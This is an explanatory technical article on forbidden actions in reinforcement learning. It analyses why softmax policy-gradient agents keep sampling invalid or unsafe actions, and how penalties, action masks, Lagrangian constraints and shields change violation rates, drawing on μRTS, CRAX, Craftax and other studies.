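# Forbidden actions in reinforcement learning: exploration, action masking and shielding

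## Forbidden actions and how a policy-gradient agent chooses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives the current state of its environment (for example, the positions of the units in a game or a robot's sensor readings) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a single number. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to raise the average return.

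In most states of most environments, there are some actions the agent should not take. A game character cannot spend gold it does not have, and a delivery robot should not drive off the loading dock. The term "forbidden action" covers all such cases. Engineers often put a filter between the agent and the environment to block these actions. The filter works while it is running, but the agent may not have learned to avoid forbidden actions itself, which matters if the filter is removed.

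### From logits to an update

The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives each action a probability in each state. The agent chooses its action at random according to those probabilities, so that it also tries actions whose value it does not yet know.

In a modern agent, the policy is a neural network that outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 13.83, so the probabilities are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The agent still picks the lowest-scoring action about one time in fourteen. Since e to any finite power is positive, a softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero.

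Policy-gradient methods train this network directly. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the expected return, and the agent estimates it from the actions it samples. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a simple example with four actions. Each has a logit of 1.0 and therefore a probability of 0.25. If the agent samples the first action and receives a return of 1, the gradient on the logits is +0.75 for that action and −0.25 for each of the others. Adding the full gradient to the logits, a far larger step than anyone would take in practice, raises the first action's probability to about 0.48 and lowers the others to about 0.17 each. If the return were −1, the signs would flip, and the first action's probability would fall to about 0.11 while the others rose to about 0.30 each.

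If every return is positive, training on raw returns raises the probability of every sampled action, including the bad ones. The usual remedy is to train on the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, and V is the expected return from following the policy from s. If a state is worth 5 on average and an action has an expected return of 3, its advantage is −2, so training lowers its probability even though the return is positive. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that using the advantage gives the gradient estimate nearly the lowest possible variance. In practice the true advantage is unknown, so the agent has to estimate it.

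Most of the experiments on forbidden actions use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO collects a batch of experience and makes several passes over it, which could change the policy too much. To prevent this, PPO clips the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability when the agent collected the batch. Once the ratio has moved past a limit, typically 20 percent, in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit on the update. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but does not determine which actions are allowed.

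### One action list for every state

A network's output layer has a fixed width, so the designer has to fix the action list before training starts. In a game, though, one state may offer five legal actions and the next one seven. Huang and Ontañón describe the standard workaround, which is to merge the actions of all states into one list. The practical reason, according to Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) in *Gym-μRTS*, is that off-the-shelf algorithms such as PPO generally assume a fixed output size, while in a strategy game both the number of units and the options open to each unit keep changing.

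*StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) presents a research interface to the game with about 300 action functions, each with its own arguments. Some are available only in certain states. "Move", for example, is available only after the player has selected a unit. The interface treats the choice of an unavailable action as an error, but it provides a list of available actions at each step so that the agent can filter its choices. A newer StarCraft II benchmark, *Two-Bridge* (2026), has a much smaller action space, but whether an action makes sense still depends on the state of the game. Attacking makes sense only while enemies are present, and moving only while the player has living units.

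OpenAI Five, the system that learned the team game Dota 2, had far fewer legal actions at a given moment than its full action space contained. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the full space at up to 1,837,080 combinations, from 30 primary actions, 4 timings, 189 possible target units and 81 map offsets. In the two games against the team OG, an average of 8.1 primary actions were available at a given moment. Hand-written filters removed the rest before the agent chose. The agent could still choose some invalid targets, and the game treated those choices as doing nothing.

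In μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game for research, an action has eight components. The agent chooses the map cell of the unit to command, one of six action types (do nothing, move, harvest, return, produce, attack), a direction for each of the four types that need one, the type of thing to produce, and the cell of the unit to attack. The game engine uses only the components that the chosen type requires. For a map of h by w cells, Huang and Ontañón count 9,216 × (hw)² combinations, or about 2.4 million on a 4 × 4 map and 3.1 billion on a 24 × 24 map. Because a softmax over billions of entries is impractical, their network makes each component a separate, smaller choice, which requires only 68 logits on the small map and 1,188 on the large one.

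That solves the size problem, but the agent can still choose illegal actions. In their test task, harvesting resources, the agent usually has two units it can command, a base and a worker. A uniformly random choice of cell hits one of them with probability 2/16 = 0.125 on the 4 × 4 map and 2/576, or about 0.0035, on the 24 × 24 map. Training begins with roughly uniform choices. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that a fresh network gives all actions similar logits, so each of n actions starts with a probability near 1/n. The untrained agent therefore needs about 8 tries on average to select a usable unit on the small map and 288 on the large one. Episodes last at most 200 steps, so on the large map the agent has about a 50% chance of going a whole episode without selecting a unit it can command,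 and selecting a unit is only the first of the eight components.

### Invalid, disabled and unsafe actions

An invalid action is one that the environment's rules do not permit in the current state, such as commanding an empty cell in μRTS or buying an item in Dota 2 without enough gold. It usually has the same effect as waiting for a step, though some designers add a reward penalty so that the agent can learn from the mistake. The state determines which actions are invalid, so an agent that can see the whole state could in principle work out which ones they are.

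A disabled action is one that would normally work but is currently unavailable. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) lists roads closed for construction, failed robot actuators and advertisements whose budget has run out. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) models the set of available actions as random, where a process outside the agent's control determines which actions are in it. A robot that sends a command to a dead motor observes that its arm has not moved. A vehicle that turns into a closed road would have to come back out, and if the reward penalizes travel time, the agent observes a penalty for the detour.

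Disabled actions are awkward because the ordinary state may not show them. A road at the same junction and hour can be open on Monday and closed on Tuesday. Chandak and colleagues warn that adding the list of available actions to the state can multiply the number of states by 2 to the power of the number of actions, which is 1,024 for ten actions and about a billion for thirty. They instead pass the set of available actions to the policy as a separate input. The distinction between disabled and invalid actions is not always sharp. A Dota 2 ability that is recharging after use is temporarily disabled, but the game's rules determine exactly when it comes back, and OpenAI's filters handled it together with abilities that had no valid target nearby.

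An unsafe action is one that the environment will carry out but that breaks a safety requirement, either immediately or later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of switching on a light, which is useful and harmless in most situations but not during a gas leak. The agent may notice nothing until the harm occurs, because it may have no sensor for gas and the damage may come many steps after the choice that made it unavoidable.

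The meaning of "invalid" varies in the literature. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid only if it is both applicable and safe, so their "invalid" covers both walking into lava and trying to descend a staircase that is not there. They also assume that in every state some valid action is better than every invalid one. This is close to true by construction for actions that do nothing, at least where waiting has no value. For unsafe actions, it depends on the reward. Carr and colleagues describe an environment in which the shorter path to the reward lies in a region with a small chance of disaster, and an agent that has not yet met the disaster may find that region more attractive. Trial and error will tend to steer an agent away from actions that waste its time, but it may not steer the agent away from actions that usually bring high reward and occasionally end in catastrophe.

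A forbidden action is also different from a bad one. Giving away the queen in chess is bad but legal, and training is meant to teach the agent which legal moves are bad.

### Counting violations

"The agent committed no violations" can mean at least three things: the agent sampled no forbidden actions from its policy, no forbidden actions were executed, or the agent reached no prohibited states. An action is executed if it reaches the environment, even if the environment then treats it as doing nothing. A prohibited state, such as the robot being at the foot of the loading dock, counts whatever sequence of actions led to it.

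The numbers of forbidden actions sampled, forbidden actions executed and prohibited states reached can easily differ. Suppose a filter inspects each sampled action and replaces unsafe ones with a safe default. The number executed is then zero, while the number sampled may be large, and only the number sampled describes the policy. The agent can still reach prohibited states when both action counts are zero, if the filter relies on a model that omits something the real environment can do. An agent may also take an unsafe action without reaching a prohibited state. Huang and Ontañón report how often per episode the agent selected an empty cell, a unit that was already busy or a unit that was not its own. Without a mask, those selections go straight to the game, so the sampled and executed counts are equal. Carr and colleagues define their safety requirement in terms of states, so the probability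 of ever reaching a state on the "avoid" list must be zero.

Rates need similar care, because a small rate per step adds up. If the agent commits a violation with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, then the probability of at least one violation in an episode of T steps is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If an agent takes a forbidden action with probability p = 0.001 at each step, the chance of at least one in a full μRTS harvesting episode of T = 200 steps is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. At p = 0.01 the chance is 87 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent would require p to be about 0.00005, or one forbidden action in 20,000 steps.

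The independence assumption is rough. An agent that misjudges a state will probably misjudge it again on the next visit, so real violations cluster, and the same number of them occurs in fewer episodes. With or without independence, the expected number of violations is the average rate times the number of steps. At an average rate of 0.001, a training run of 500,000 steps, the length Huang and Ontañón used, would contain about 500 violations. That many would matter for a robot near the edge of a dock, though not for an agent clicking on empty cells.

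### Four ways to intervene

Designers have two places to act on these rates: the objective that training optimises, and the step between the policy and the environment.

A penalty is a negative reward that the environment adds whenever the agent takes a forbidden action. An action mask lists the allowed actions in each state. Every other action gets probability zero before the agent samples, in practice by replacing its logit with a large negative number. A shield uses a model of the environment and a written safety specification to block or replace unsafe actions, including those that would cause harm only later.

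The entropy bonus is a term in the training objective, weighted by a coefficient β, that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. Schulman and colleagues include it in PPO as an optional term to keep the agent exploring. Without a mask, the bonus applies to every action, including forbidden ones.

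## Why an unrestricted agent samples forbidden actions, and what penalties change

An agent without a mask or a shield can learn which actions to avoid only from the rewards that follow them. Its violation rate starts high, falls more and more slowly as violations become rare, and never reaches exactly zero. A reward penalty can make the rate fall faster, but it can also stop the agent from learning its task.

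### The starting rate

A softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, but that probability can be very small if the logits are far apart. If the logits of n actions all lie within a range of width R, each action has a probability of at least 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^R). For ten actions and R = 10, this minimum is about one in 200,000. With only two actions, the less likely one has a probability of 1 percent when the logits differ by 4.6 and 0.1 percent when they differ by 6.9. Each further tenfold reduction requires increasing the difference by another 2.3.

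An untrained policy network gives every action nearly the same probability, so if m of its n actions are forbidden, it picks a forbidden one on about m/n of its steps. In OpenAI Five, an average of 8.1 of the 30 primary actions were available, so a uniform choice among all 30, without the action filters, would have picked an unavailable action 73 percent of the time.

### The update to a single logit

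Suppose the agent samples action b in some state. The gradient of log π(b) with respect to the logit of action a is 1 − π(a) if b is a, and −π(a) otherwise (hence the +0.75 and −0.25 in the earlier example with four equal logits). Training multiplies this gradient by the advantage A(b). Averaging over the actions the agent might have sampled gives

Σ_b π(b) · (1[b = a] − π(a)) · A(b) = π(a)A(a) − π(a) · Σ_b π(b)A(b) = π(a)A(a),

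where 1[b = a] is 1 if b is a and 0 otherwise. The last sum disappears because advantages average to zero under the policy. For problems with many states, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove the same formula with an extra factor proportional to how often the agent visits the state.

The factor π(a) slows learning. If a forbidden action has an advantage of −1, the expected update to its logit is −0.25 when its probability is 0.25, but only −0.001 when its probability is 0.001. The action is just as bad in both cases, but the agent tries it less often in the second, and it learns to avoid an action mostly by taking it. The visits on which the agent takes action a contribute a share 1 − π(a) of the expected update, which is 99 percent for an action with a probability of 1 percent.

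### Two actions and a value gap

The simplest case has one state and two actions, where the allowed action is worth Δ more than the forbidden one. Let p be the probability of the forbidden action. The average value is then pΔ below that of the allowed action, so the allowed action has an advantage of pΔ and the forbidden one has an advantage of −(1 − p)Δ. By the formula above, the allowed logit rises at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ and the forbidden logit falls at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p)Δ. Since p falls by p(1 − p) for each unit of gap,

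dp/dt = −2Δ · p²(1 − p)².

This is exact gradient flow, which uses the true gradient and takes infinitely small steps. Once p is small, the equation is close to dp/dt = −2Δp², so 1/p grows by 2Δ per unit of time and p is roughly 1/(2Δt). With a learning rate η and t counted in updates, p is roughly 1/(2ηΔt).

If the agent makes one choice per update, the expected number of violations so far is the integral of p, which grows like (log t)/(2ηΔ). The growth is logarithmic because each violation widens the logit gap by about 2ηΔ, so each tenfold reduction in p takes about the same number of violations but ten times as many updates as the one before. For Δ = 1, η = 0.01 and a start at p = 0.5, the full solution gives these figures.

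| Probability of the forbidden action | Updates needed | Expected violations so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 660 | 154 |
| 0.01 | 5,400 | 279 |
| 0.001 | 51,000 | 395 |
| 0.0001 | 500,000 | 511 |

Each further row would add about 115 violations, so the total would grow without limit. In single precision, the probability rounds to zero once the logit gap passes about 104, but by this calculation training would need more than 10⁴⁶ updates to reach that gap.

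The derivation omits the entropy bonus. It also gives each state its own logits, whereas in a real network an update in one state also changes the policy in others.

### How this compares with the published rates

Mei and colleagues study a single state with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that with exact gradients, a uniform start and a learning rate of 0.4, the expected reward after t updates is at most 5K²/t below the best possible, and that these shortfalls add up to at most 5K² log T + 1 over T updates. They also prove that for any learning rate up to 1, the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t) once t is large enough, where Δ is the gap in reward between the best action and the second best, so no such rate can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/t.

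In the two-action case, the shortfall is pΔ, which is about 1/(2ηt), or 1.25/t at the paper's learning rate. This lies between the paper's lower bound of Δ²/(6t) and its upper bound of 20/t. The approximation doesn't depend on the gap Δ, because a larger gap makes violations rarer but means each one loses more reward. Two agents can therefore have nearly the same reward curve late in training but very different numbers of violations. With more than two actions, the lower bound alone doesn't guarantee continuing violations, because the shortfall could come from allowed but inferior actions.

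Training can take far longer in problems with many states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs an example with at most three actions per state. Even with exact gradients and a uniform start, training needs at least (c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))) updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The key states form a chain, and if one takes t updates, the state two places later takes at least about t^1.5. Leaving constants aside, 1,000 updates for one state become about 32,000 two places later and 5.6 million two places after that. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness to the probability of the best action coming close to zero, so the factor π(a) is again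 the cause.

Li and colleagues designed their example to be hard, and ordinary tasks may be nothing like it. But it shows why Δ is not fixed when there are many states. An action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards, so until the agent behaves sensibly in later states, training can make the wrong action more likely in earlier ones.

They contrast this with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the update and has a bound that does not depend on the number of states. In the two-action case, the rescaling removes the factor π(a), so the logit gap grows by ηΔ at every update and p falls exponentially. The expected violations then add up to only ln 2/(ηΔ) however long training lasts, or about 69 with the table's settings.

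PPO does not necessarily escape the 1/t law, even though Li and colleagues place it in the natural-gradient family. The exact calculation uses the forbidden action's advantage at every update, whether or not the agent has taken that action, but a real agent has to estimate the advantage from samples. An action with a probability of 0.0001 is absent from about four in five batches of 2,048 steps. The 1/(2Δt) formula is more useful for understanding why learning slows down than for forecasting a particular PPO run.

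### What a reward penalty does

In the two-action case, a penalty of size c widens the gap to Δ + c, and the probability of the forbidden action falls roughly as 1/(2η(Δ + c)t).

A penalty helps most with invalid actions, because their gap is small without one. In a state worth V under good play, an invalid action that only wastes a step is worth γV, so the gap is (1 − γ)V. With γ = 0.99 and V = 1, the gap is 0.01, and a penalty of 0.1 makes it eleven times larger. Before the agent has found any reward, V and the gap are both zero, so the agent can't learn to avoid invalid actions without a penalty. However, a larger gap only divides the number of violations by a constant, and the agent still commits them at a rate of about 1/t.

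A small penalty can fail to discourage unsafe actions. Suppose an unsafe shortcut earns 0.3 more reward than the safe route. With a penalty of 0.1, the shortcut is still 0.2 better, so training makes violations more common. If the penalty applies only when harm occurs, and harm follows one use in a thousand, the penalty must exceed 300 before the safe route is better on average.

A penalty that makes the unsafe action only slightly worse than the best one can also leave the agent choosing it for a long time. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that initially chooses the worst action with 94 percent probability. If the best action starts at 5 percent and the second best at 1 percent, the policy is close to optimal within 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy moves to the second-best action first and needs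 more than 7,000 updates to leave it. If that second-best action were unsafe, the agent would mostly commit violations for thousands of updates.

### When the penalty is too large

A very large penalty can make doing nothing better than attempting the task, because the agent incurs the penalty while it is still learning. Suppose an attempt at a useful action succeeds with probability q and earns R, and otherwise incurs the penalty c. Attempting it beats doing nothing only if qR > (1 − q)c. With R = 1 and q = 1/8, the chance of picking a usable unit at random on the 4 × 4 μRTS map, the penalty must be below 1/7, or about 0.14. The true threshold is lower because a harvest also needs the right action type and direction.

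Practice would raise q, but once doing nothing has the higher average value, training makes the agent less likely to attempt anything. As π(a) falls for the useful action, the agent tries it too rarely to discover that it has become worthwhile.

Huang and Ontañón tested penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 in μRTS. On the 4 × 4 map, agents with no penalty ended training with an average return of 30 and about five invalid unit selections per episode. A penalty of 0.01 nearly eliminated the invalid selections and raised the return to 40, which counts as solving the task in this experiment. With a penalty of 0.1, the return was 30 again, the average that three successes and one complete failure would give over the four runs. With a penalty of 1, the agents selected no invalid units and earned nothing. On the larger maps, every penalty failed, while agents with a mask solved the task on all of them.

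Safety penalties can have the same effect. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained PPO agents to cross a simulated city without entering a military zone or a cell occupied by a pedestrian. At each step, the agent chose a direction and traveled to the next intersection. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and a violation ended the episode. On the larger of two maps, where the safe route is a long detour, the researchers tried six penalties from 0.1 to 1.0. No agent learned to reach the goal with any of these penalties, and each setting averaged between 139 and 147 violations over 500,000 steps. Without a penalty, agents learned the route but committed far more violations. On the smaller map, agents reached the goal with every penalty, but raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced violations only from 112 to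 99.

The two-action formula predicts a bigger effect from a tenfold increase in the penalty. One likely reason for the difference is that Huang and Ontañón's PPO implementation normalises the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If penalties are the only nonzero rewards in a batch, making them ten times larger barely changes the normalised advantages. The size of a penalty therefore matters mainly relative to the task reward. The software library that Ascari and colleagues used also normalises advantages by default, so the size of the penalty may hardly have mattered on the larger map, where the agents were not finding the goal.

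### Setting a limit and letting the penalty adjust

Constrained training lets the designer choose an acceptable amount of harm and leaves the algorithm to find the penalty. The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Each step has a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 as well as a reward. The agent has to find a policy π that maximises the expected total reward V(π) while keeping the expected total cost C(π) at or below a limit d. If each violation has a cost of 1, all other steps have a cost of 0, and there is no discounting, C(π) is the expected number of violations per episode.

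Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a term of the objective,

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is never negative. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. The policy step is ordinary PPO with the advantage A_r − λA_c, where A_r and A_c are the advantages for reward and cost, and this amounts to a reward penalty of λ per unit of cost. The multiplier step is

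λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − d)),

where Ĉ is the measured cost and α a step size. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and α = 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. If the cost drops to 10, λ falls by the same amount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

### Why a limit on the average permits violations

Suppose an unsafe action earns g more reward than the safe one, and each use counts as one violation. A policy that takes the unsafe action with probability p gains pg in expected reward and commits p violations on average. If the limit is an average of 0.05 violations, the best permitted policy takes the unsafe action 5 percent of the time. Constrained training that works perfectly would therefore produce an agent that uses its whole allowance of violations.

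The limit also does little to constrain single episodes. When costs cannot be negative and average at most d, Markov's inequality guarantees only that no more than 1/k of episodes cost k times d or more. With a limit of 25, up to a quarter of episodes could cost 100 or more.

Costs can be distributed very unevenly across episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) evaluates PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adaptive multiplier, on the simulated driving task SafetyCarReach. After training, 20.8 percent of episodes exceeded the cost limit, and most of those (13.2 percent of all episodes) exceeded four times the limit. The evaluation used deterministic actions, so random sampling from the policy does not explain these violations.

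Setting the cost limit to zero does not stop a softmax policy from sampling unsafe actions. The policy gives every action a positive probability, so the expected cost stays above zero as long as the agent can reach a state with an unsafe action. The measured cost is never below the limit, so λ can rise but never fall. Ascari and colleagues tried a zero limit on their larger map with four step sizes for λ, running each three times.

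| Step size for λ | Average return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

The two middle returns are two thirds and one third of the top one, which suggests that two of the three agents solved the task at a step size of 0.02 and only one did at 0.05. If so, updating the multiplier faster made more agents fail to learn the task, as a large fixed penalty does, rather than making them more careful while still reaching the goal.

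### Why the multiplier oscillates

The same two-action example shows how the multiplier can overshoot. Training stops changing the policy when λ = g, because the penalty then exactly cancels the advantage of the unsafe action. Suppose p starts above the limit. The multiplier rises, and once it passes g, p begins to fall. The multiplier keeps rising until p reaches the limit. At that point λ is still above g, so p continues to fall. The multiplier then starts to decrease, but p can't rise until λ drops below g. By then p is well under the limit, and it passes the limit again on its way back up.

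With exact gradients and very small steps, this cycle repeats forever without damping. λ returns to its starting value after each full cycle, so the average cost over the cycle equals the limit. The policy's cost at any one moment may still be far above the limit, and a designer who stops training at such a moment gets an unsafe agent.

Training also oscillates on larger problems. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it tested on simulated robots struggled to find a consistently safe policy because they oscillated near the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a known problem even with a single multiplier. It finds that the oscillation gets worse when a network supplies a separate multiplier for each state,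 partly because the network can penalise safe states near dangerous ones.

One remedy is to use a PID controller, a tool from control engineering, to adjust λ according to the current excess cost and its recent trend, as well as the accumulated excess that the basic rule uses. The controller can lower the penalty as soon as the cost starts to drop, before it falls below the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and shows that the basic and PID rules are special cases of this controller.

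Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method from 2017, applies the cost limit at each update instead of slowly adjusting a multiplier. It considers only policies close to the current one and, among those whose predicted cost is within the limit, picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the current policy is already over the limit, CPO takes a step that reduces the cost. In both comparisons in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), CPO stayed safe during training while a Lagrangian method committed significant violations. In *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, CPO quickly reduced violations of inventory limits, but so did a Lagrangian method that restricts each update in a similar way. The small, controlled steps may therefore explain much of the improvement. CPO's predictions rely on samples and approximations, and it still limits only the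 average cost.

### Violations during and after training

Tomilin and colleagues measured both on CRAX, a set of eight simulated robot tasks, such as reaching goals among hazards or walking below a speed limit, each with three levels of difficulty. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, with ten runs per setting. The researchers counted a final policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25, so a safe policy may still commit violations in every episode. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each method was safe, and the number of the 24 combinations of task and level on which it earned the highest reward of any safe method.

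| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| PPO, costs subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 6 |

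P3O raises its penalty while the cost is over the limit, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy. The fixed penalty did well on the easiest level and badly on the others, as expected if each task needs its own penalty. PPO-Lagrangian was safe almost everywhere but rarely earned the highest reward.

For the last four methods, Tomilin and colleagues also tracked how far the cost exceeded the limit during training on the easiest level. On the task of walking below a speed limit, all four ended up safe, but three had exceeded the limit earlier in training. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within it but barely learned to walk. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. The PID multiplier led to less excess cost than the basic one on every task where either went over the limit, so the damping appears to work.

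All four methods noticeably exceeded the limit during training on two navigation tasks, pushing a block to a goal and circling inside a boundary. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

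## How avoiding an action in one state suppresses it in others

The calculations so far gave each state its own logits, so training never changed the logits of a state the agent didn't visit. A neural network computes the logits of every state from the same parameters. The simplest shared parameter is the bias, a constant that the last layer adds to an action's logit in every state. If training lowers the bias for one action, that action becomes less likely in all of them.

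Zabounidis and colleagues showed how parameters shared across states can suppress actions that are rarely valid. Suppose an agent is exploring a dungeon corridor that ends in a staircase, and the action "descend" works only on the staircase. Trying it in the corridor wastes a step, so updates there lower its logit. Because the parameters are shared, these updates also lower the logit at the staircase, which the agent has never visited. By the time the agent arrives, it may almost never choose the one action it needs. They call this valid action suppression. Huang and Ontañón had already justified masking theoretically, but they did not explain why agents without a mask do worse.

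### The theorem and its two conditions

The last layer of a policy network receives a feature vector φ(s), a list of numbers that describes the state. The theorem assumes that the logit of action a is the inner product φ(s)·w_a, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by a weight for that action. It also assumes that training changes the weights but not the features, and that all n actions start with equal probability. It covers an action a that is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in an unvisited state s*.

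The first condition is that in every visited state, a is worse than the best valid action by some margin δ(s) > 0. The second is that the features of s* align with those of the visited states:

φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0, where c(s) = π(a | s)·|A(s, a)|.

The expectation E is over the states the agent visits, so states where the agent often tries a, or where a is especially bad, count for more. The alignment condition is easy to satisfy because many networks use ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative. The inner product of two such feature vectors is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if no unit is active in both states.

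Under these conditions, after T updates,

π_T(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K_T)/n,

where K_T is the total amount by which the logit of a has fallen at s*.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from the expected update to a single logit, π(a | s)A(s, a). If action a has a negative advantage in every visited state, this update is a negative number, −c(s), in each of them. The update to the weights w_a is then −η times the average of c(s)φ(s), where η is the learning rate. The inner product of this update with φ(s*) is the change in the logit at s*. The alignment condition makes this change negative, with size κ = η φ(s*)·E[c(s)φ(s)]. Adding up κ over all T updates gives the total decrease, K_T.

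A lower logit doesn't guarantee a lower probability, because the other logits might have fallen too. The second step rules this out. Advantages average to zero under the policy, so in each state the quantities π(j | s)A(s, j) sum to zero over all actions j. The weight updates for the n actions therefore also sum to zero, and so do the logit changes at any state, including s*. If the logit of "descend" falls by 1 at s*, the other actions' logits rise by a total of 1.

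The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average exponent. For example, the exponentials of logit changes of +1 and −1 add up to e + 1/e ≈ 3.09, while those of two unchanged logits add up to 2. The logit changes at s* average to zero, so their exponentials add up to at least n. The softmax probability of a is e^(−K_T) divided by that sum, so it is at most e^(−K_T)/n.

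In the first step of the March 2026 version of the proof, Zabounidis and colleagues infer from the margin δ(s) that a has an advantage of at most −δ(s)(1 − π(a | s)), but this doesn't follow. Suppose an agent faces a strong monster. It attacks 98 percent of the time, which is worth 0, and flees 1 percent of the time, which is worth 1. The other 1 percent of the time it tries "descend", which wastes a step and is worth 0.5. "Descend" is worse than the best valid action by 0.5, but the policy's average is only 0.015, so "descend" has an advantage of +0.485 and training makes it more likely.

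The rest of the argument depends only on the invalid action having a negative advantage, so assuming this directly fixes the argument. The assumption is that in every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the policy's average, not just worse than the best action. This is plausible in an empty corridor, but less certain early in training in dangerous places, where much of what the agent does is worse than standing still.

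### An example with 43 actions

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a survival game of the same name as a benchmark. The game has 43 actions, so a uniform policy gives each a probability of 1/43, or about 0.023. Suppose the agent has visited one kind of corridor state, where "descend" is worth 1 less than each of the other 42 actions. Let the feature vectors of the corridor and the staircase have length 1 and inner product 0.8, and let the learning rate be 0.01.

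The first update lowers the logit of "descend" by 0.01 × 0.0233 × 0.977 ≈ 0.000227 in the corridor, and by 80 percent of that, 0.000182, at the staircase. Later updates are smaller because κ contains the probability of "descend" in the corridor, which is also falling. If the updates stayed the same size, the bound at the staircase would reach 0.0001 after about 30,000 of them. The figures below account for the shrinking updates.

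| Upper bound at the staircase | K_T | Probability in the corridor | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.008 | 8,200 |
| 0.001 | 3.15 | 0.0004 | 227,000 |
| 0.0001 | 5.45 | 0.00002 | 4.4 million |

The last tenfold reduction takes about 18 times as many updates as all the training before it. In this example, the decay is exponential only in K_T, which grows roughly like the logarithm of T, whereas Zabounidis and colleagues describe it as exponential in the number of gradient steps. K_T grows this slowly because of the same factor π(a) that slows the learning of violations. Once the agent has stopped trying "descend" in the corridor, further updates barely suppress it at the staircase.

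The update counts don't predict how many updates a real network would need. Feature vectors with hundreds of entries can have a length much greater than 1, and the effect of each update grows with the square of that length.

### Measurements in Craftax and MiniHack

Craftax suits the question because nearly identical states can differ in which actions are valid. Its world has nine floors connected by ladders, and an action whose preconditions are not met only uses up a step. "Descend" requires the agent to stand on a downward ladder and to have killed at least eight monsters on that floor. A ladder looks almost the same after seven kills as after eight, but "Descend" is valid only after the eighth.

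Zabounidis and colleagues trained PPO agents for a billion frames (steps of the game), with four runs per setting. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames (about 12,000 gradient steps with their batch settings). It stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames.

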